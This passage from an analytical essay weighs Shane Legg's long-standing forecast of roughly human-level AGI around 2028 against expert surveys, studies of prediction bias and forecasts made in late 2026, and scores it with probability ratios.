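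The evidence about Legg's motives is weaker. He too had been arguing in September that capabilities must not get ahead of safety, and an earlier date strengthens that argument. But he could have raised his number then, when he was launching the institute and speaking to the *Financial Times*. Instead, he told the paper that nothing had changed.

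## How the forecast compares with others, and how much credit it earns

Legg's forecast was early even for the small field of AGI research. In March 2009, nine months before his blog post, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, estimated when AI would reach several milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that all but four were doing AI research. One milestone was the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass as human. The median dates for it were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

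A closer comparison is *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), which collected 35 responses at a machine intelligence conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in January 2011. Its question was almost identical to the one Legg answered for LessWrong that year. Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028 and 90% by 2050, while the median respondent gave 10% and 50% for the same years. Nobody who answered put the 50% date earlier than 2030.

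The table adds two more surveys listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012, probably including Legg. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013, one of them leading AI researchers. For this poll, the table gives the median dates for all four groups combined.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
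|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 participants | March 2009 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 participants | March 2009 | Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Legg, blog curve | December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | late 2020 | December 2026 | mid-2036 |
| FHI conference | January 2011 | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Legg, interview | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
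| Kruel's experts | 2011–12 | Human-level AI | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Legg's blog curve reaches 10% at about the same time as most of these groups' forecasts but, unlike them, he thought AGI wouldn't take much longer than that. His curve reaches 90% in 2036, almost four decades before the AGI-09 medians for the Turing test do.

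These people were not all forecasting the same event. When participants in the AGI-09 survey asked about the Turing test, the organisers told them to imagine an hour-long one, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. If a current model could pass the hour-long test, the participants' median of 2040 was much too late, even though Legg doesn't think his own event has happened yet. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, so it is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, which explains some of the gap between their respondents' forecasts and his.

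Two people whose dates agreed with Legg's were forecasting different events from his. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a computer that passes the Turing test. His forecast isn't independent support for Legg's either, because Legg formed his view after reading him. Tim Tyler, who commented in 2009 that his estimate matched Legg's "to the year", had drawn a curve with a peak around 2025 and a wide spread. But in *How long before superintelligence?*, Tyler was dating the arrival of a machine vastly smarter than people in most domains. He expected it soon after human-level AI, so the difference may have seemed small to him.

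Legg's date would have looked eccentric outside the AGI field. In a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, a handpicked group of academics were asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues report that 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

The AGI-09 participants also underestimated how much money would matter. When the organisers asked them to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, most moved their dates by only a few years, and several thought that much money would slow the field down. Many expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated researchers. Legg's view that hardware would soon stop being the obstacle was fairly similar, and neither he nor they foresaw how far companies would get by spending more on the same kind of model.

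### The usual answer

People have joked for decades that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke on a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He used the year by which the forecaster thought AI was 50% likely, if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave only a range. He then measured how many years after the prediction it fell.

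Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, so the recent forecasters may have been repeating an old mistake. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for another popular jibe, that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

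Legg's forecast fits the pattern very well. In December 2009, the midpoint of his interval was about 17 years away and his mean about 18. Hassabis's "around 20 years" is in the middle of the range.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why expertise might not help. Experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets feedback on the arrival of AGI. They particularly criticize forecasters who extrapolate computer speed to some property of the brain and expect AI at that point. That method works only if AI needs no new insight, just more effort, or "grind", and a forecaster has to show that this is the case. This criticism applies only partly to Legg, who said that algorithms were the main question. But he then guessed when the insight would come, and Armstrong and Sotala consider such guesses close to hopeless. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict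 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, found a mistake that removed the basis for Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts predict no differently from other people. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that the public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a miscommunication over what the data meant.

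The predictions still clustered after the correction. Armstrong sorted them again for Grace, this time by profession, and counted those that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the correction makes the objection to Legg slightly stronger, because predictions in that range are most common in his own field.

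It is weaker among people who did not volunteer a prediction. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports the results of Donald Michie's 1973 poll of 63 people working in or around AI. Seventeen expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 correctly said it would take more than 50.

If about half of all AGI researchers give a date in the popular range regardless of what they know, then Legg's date being in that range is hardly evidence that he had good reasons for his forecast. It isn't evidence that he lacked them either, because a forecaster with excellent reasons to expect AGI in 2028 would also have had to say "18 years" in 2009.

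### A date that stayed put

The best reply on Legg's behalf is that he kept 2028 until it was about two years away.

That is unusual. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys, six years apart, in which Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach the same 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the surveys, about halfway between staying fixed and remaining the same number of years away.

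Alexander's article also gives a reason to be cautious about crediting Legg. In 2016 the researchers predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT could do it, a new sample from the same field said 2025. Alexander suspects that both groups gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, and that the first group happened to be asked at the right moment. Legg wasn't doing this year after year, since he refused to move his date. But his first guess, in about 1999, may have been made the same way, with 26 years as the number that sounded reasonable.

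Legg also gave probabilities, so anybody can calculate how surprising a given outcome would be under his forecast. Armstrong had to turn phrases such as "within thirty years" in other forecasts into dates before he could compare them, and had to decide whether they meant a range or a deadline.

### One forecaster out of many

If a hundred people each pick a year at random between 2015 and 2064, about two of them will name the year AGI arrives, whichever year that is. A journalist who tracks one of them down afterwards has found someone who guessed right by luck. Many more than a hundred people had published or submitted a date by 2012, and a single online poll in 2007 drew 888 responses.

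Legg's case is somewhat better than that, because people singled him out before anyone knew whether his forecast was right. But they did so after AI had started to progress quickly, and they had heard of him because DeepMind had succeeded. An equally careful blogger who predicted 2060 and worked outside AI wouldn't have been interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as Legg was.

The pool was also biased towards early dates. AI Impacts (2015) points out that people who expect AI in ten years talk about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, and that publishers find their claims more interesting. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* adds that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, especially AGI researchers, and estimates that the resulting bias could be decades. If AGI does come early, the group will look good at forecasting largely because of how it was selected.

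Armstrong and Sotala distinguish a timeline, which is a prediction of when something will happen, from a plan, which is a prediction that it will happen if somebody does certain things. Legg's forecast became partly a plan as well as a timeline once he co-founded DeepMind to build AGI and began working to make the forecast come true. DeepMind's results attracted money and rivals, and OpenAI's founders started their laboratory partly because they did not want Google to reach AGI alone.

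Legg has helped build the technology he forecasts, so if his forecast comes true, his own work may be part of the reason. A correct forecast would therefore be weaker evidence that he can predict developments he doesn't influence. His involvement could also have made the forecast less accurate. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that people are quite good at estimating how long a project will take unless they are working on it themselves. His influence matters most when judging how far to trust his next forecast, because he had more power over the course of AI in 2012, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, than he has now that several of the world's largest companies are.

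### Scoring the forecast early

A fair way to avoid the lottery-winner problem is to compare Legg with people chosen before the outcome was known, such as the AGI-09 participants. For any outcome, the probability Legg gave it can be divided by the probability a rival gave it. If Legg said 60% and his rival 20%, the outcome would count three to one in Legg's favour. The ratio can be calculated before anything happens, so it shows in advance how much credit each forecaster stands to gain or lose.

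The AGI-09 medians give only three dates, so the table assumes that the probability rises evenly from 10% in 2020 to 50% in 2040. This gives 30% by 2030 and 42% by 2036. A smooth log-normal curve through the same two points gives 32% and 43%, so the choice of method makes little difference. All dates refer to the start of the year.

| AGI arrives | Legg, blog curve | Legg, interview | AGI-09 medians |
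|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 68% | 57% | 30% |
| From 2030 to 2035 | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| In 2036 or later, or never | 11% | 28% | 58% |

If AGI arrives before 2030, Legg's blog forecast will have given that outcome about 2.3 times the probability implied by the AGI-09 medians. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, the medians will have implied about 5.3 times the probability that Legg's forecast gave. Someone who started at even odds on which forecast was better should put the chance that it was Legg's at about 70% in the first case and 16% in the second.

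So even complete success would earn Legg only moderate credit, because the AGI-09 participants gave AGI by 2030 almost a one-in-three chance. He stood to lose more than he could gain because he left so little probability for late dates, the fault Shulman had found with his interval in 2009. His interview answers were less risky, since they would win by a factor of 1.9 if AGI arrived before 2030 and lose by only 2.1 if it arrived after 2036.

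Legg's forecast is already slightly behind that of the AGI-09 participants. The chance of AGI arriving by December 2026 was 50% on his blog curve and about 24% on the AGI-09 medians. If it hasn't arrived, and Legg believes it hasn't, that result favours the participants by about 1.5 to one. He would move ahead if AGI arrived between now and 2030, because he gave that outcome an 18% chance and they gave it 6%.

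The credit Legg earns also depends on which forecast his is compared with. The FHI respondents gave AGI only about a 14% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2036, by the same straight-line method. Legg's interview forecast gains a factor of four over theirs if AGI comes before 2030 and loses a factor of 2.7 if it hasn't arrived by 2036. This comparison is the fairest in one way, because Legg and the respondents answered nearly the same question, although Sandberg and Bostrom spelled out a demanding definition. They also warned readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt", because the respondents had selected themselves and only about 41% of those present handed in a form.

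### Other forecasts in late 2026

Legg's original date has become less unusual among people who follow AI closely, but experts in the largest surveys still expect human-level AI about two decades later than he does.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all desk work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
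| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Elon Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive capabilities | Two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
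| Legg | November 2026 | Presumably minimal AGI | 65% "before 2028" |

The researchers' date comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 people with papers at leading conferences. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 2060. Answers to these surveys depend heavily on wording. According to Alexander, Grace asked two questions in 2016 that she meant to be equivalent, but the median date was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for automating every occupation.

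The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most careful of the newer surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 overall, whereas Legg's old curve, updated to today, gives almost 90%.

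The LEAP definition is far harder to meet than Legg's minimal AGI, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Legg expects even full AGI in the early 2030s.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a much bolder forecast than Legg's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything, and so far more capable than Legg's minimal AGI, will arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed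 much". They changed their minds mainly because of a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was causing some 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich gives no definition, so nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

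The forecasting site Metaculus has the opposite problem, because its definition is so specific that it may not capture what people mean by AGI. Alexander describes its harder AGI question, which requires a system to answer expert questions, pass programming interviews, survive a Turing test and assemble a Lego set. A brilliant system that couldn't handle physical objects would fail, while one that passed might still be unable to hold down an office job for a month. A Metaculus date therefore isn't directly comparable to Legg's.

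Sceptics have seldom offered a date of their own. Gary Marcus offers bets instead, and in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) he says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar wager against Musk's predictions and got no reply. He is doubtful because AI systems still make things up and can't write a novel or an article worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The first failing is relevant to minimal AGI, but the second isn't, since few people could do that either.

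Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more troubling objection to forecasts of AGI in 2027. He compares forecasts of the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times what Google found. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and he thinks the gap is growing. Naam published this eleven days after the AI Futures Project's update, which also relied heavily on what was happening inside an AI company. They can both be right about the present if AI greatly speeds up research but still fails at long, messy jobs. They would then disagree about whether faster research will soon fix those failures.

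### Eighteen months and eighteen years

Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress, which seems to favour people who gave early dates. The error was largest in mathematics. According to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI did so in less than two years. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

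Forecasters had done well on the same benchmark over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 and a result of 40.7%. Forecasts for the other benchmarks were mostly close too. The worst, for a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

Counting each benchmark that people underestimated as a separate point in Legg's favor would be a mistake. Most of the misses follow from the speedup in AI progress that Todd says came after 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Todd didn't know whether the faster trend would last, and the next surprise could easily go the other way. The AI researchers Grace surveyed looked very accurate when Alexander checked their 2016 answers, but the answers AI researchers gave in 2022 were very inaccurate.

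An 18-month forecast also tests a different skill, judging how much further companies' current methods will go. In 2009 the transformer had not been invented, and Legg had to guess that something like it would be. He could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

One old survey tests experts in AI over nearly the right length of time. Tyler reproduces a 1997 poll that asked 29 Go programmers and players when a program would become world champion. Fifteen named 2090 or later. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The closest guesses were 2010 (three people) and 2023 (one person). Most of the experts guessed far too late, and a small, early minority was nearly right. But another person had said 2005, and in 1997 there was no obvious way to tell which of the optimists to believe.

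The recent misses are better evidence about Legg's rivals than about Legg. The LEAP experts predicted this spring that by the end of 2026 AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. People who are surprised that quickly probably haven't thought hard about how fast AI is advancing, so their forecast of 2050 deserves less weight. It still deserves some weight because LEAP's definition of AGI, which limits cost and covers every occupation, depends on practical usefulness as well as test scores. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far.

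### What the interest in early dates is worth

Early dates help the heads of AI companies attract money and staff. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that marketing was part of the reason for some of the boldest AI predictions. Musk is the obvious example. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he promised superhuman ability at everything digital by the end of 2027. Both deadlines were between one and two years away when he set them.

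AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The misses include Musk's, one by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by that year. This result seems to conflict with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, largely because the two judge predictions differently. The Ledger grades whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was, so he would count one that came true a year late as a near miss. The Ledger's sample is also very small, and it deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

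The people in charge of AI companies would lean towards early dates even if all of them were sincere, because optimists are more likely to found such companies. They also see unreleased models months before anyone else does, which gives them a real advantage in predicting next year but almost none in predicting 2035.

People who own no shares in an AI company can also have a reason to forecast early dates. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and its case is much more urgent if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027. But the group publishes its models, definitions and past errors, so readers can check its argument without trusting its motives. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measures they could count was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%.

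Legg's 2009 forecast needs the smallest discount for self-interest of any he has given. He was hoping to find funding, but he published the forecast on a personal blog, with a 90% interval that ran to 2036 and was unlikely to appeal to investors. He later gave his 65% figure as a senior figure at one of the companies competing to build AGI, to an audience that already expected it soon.
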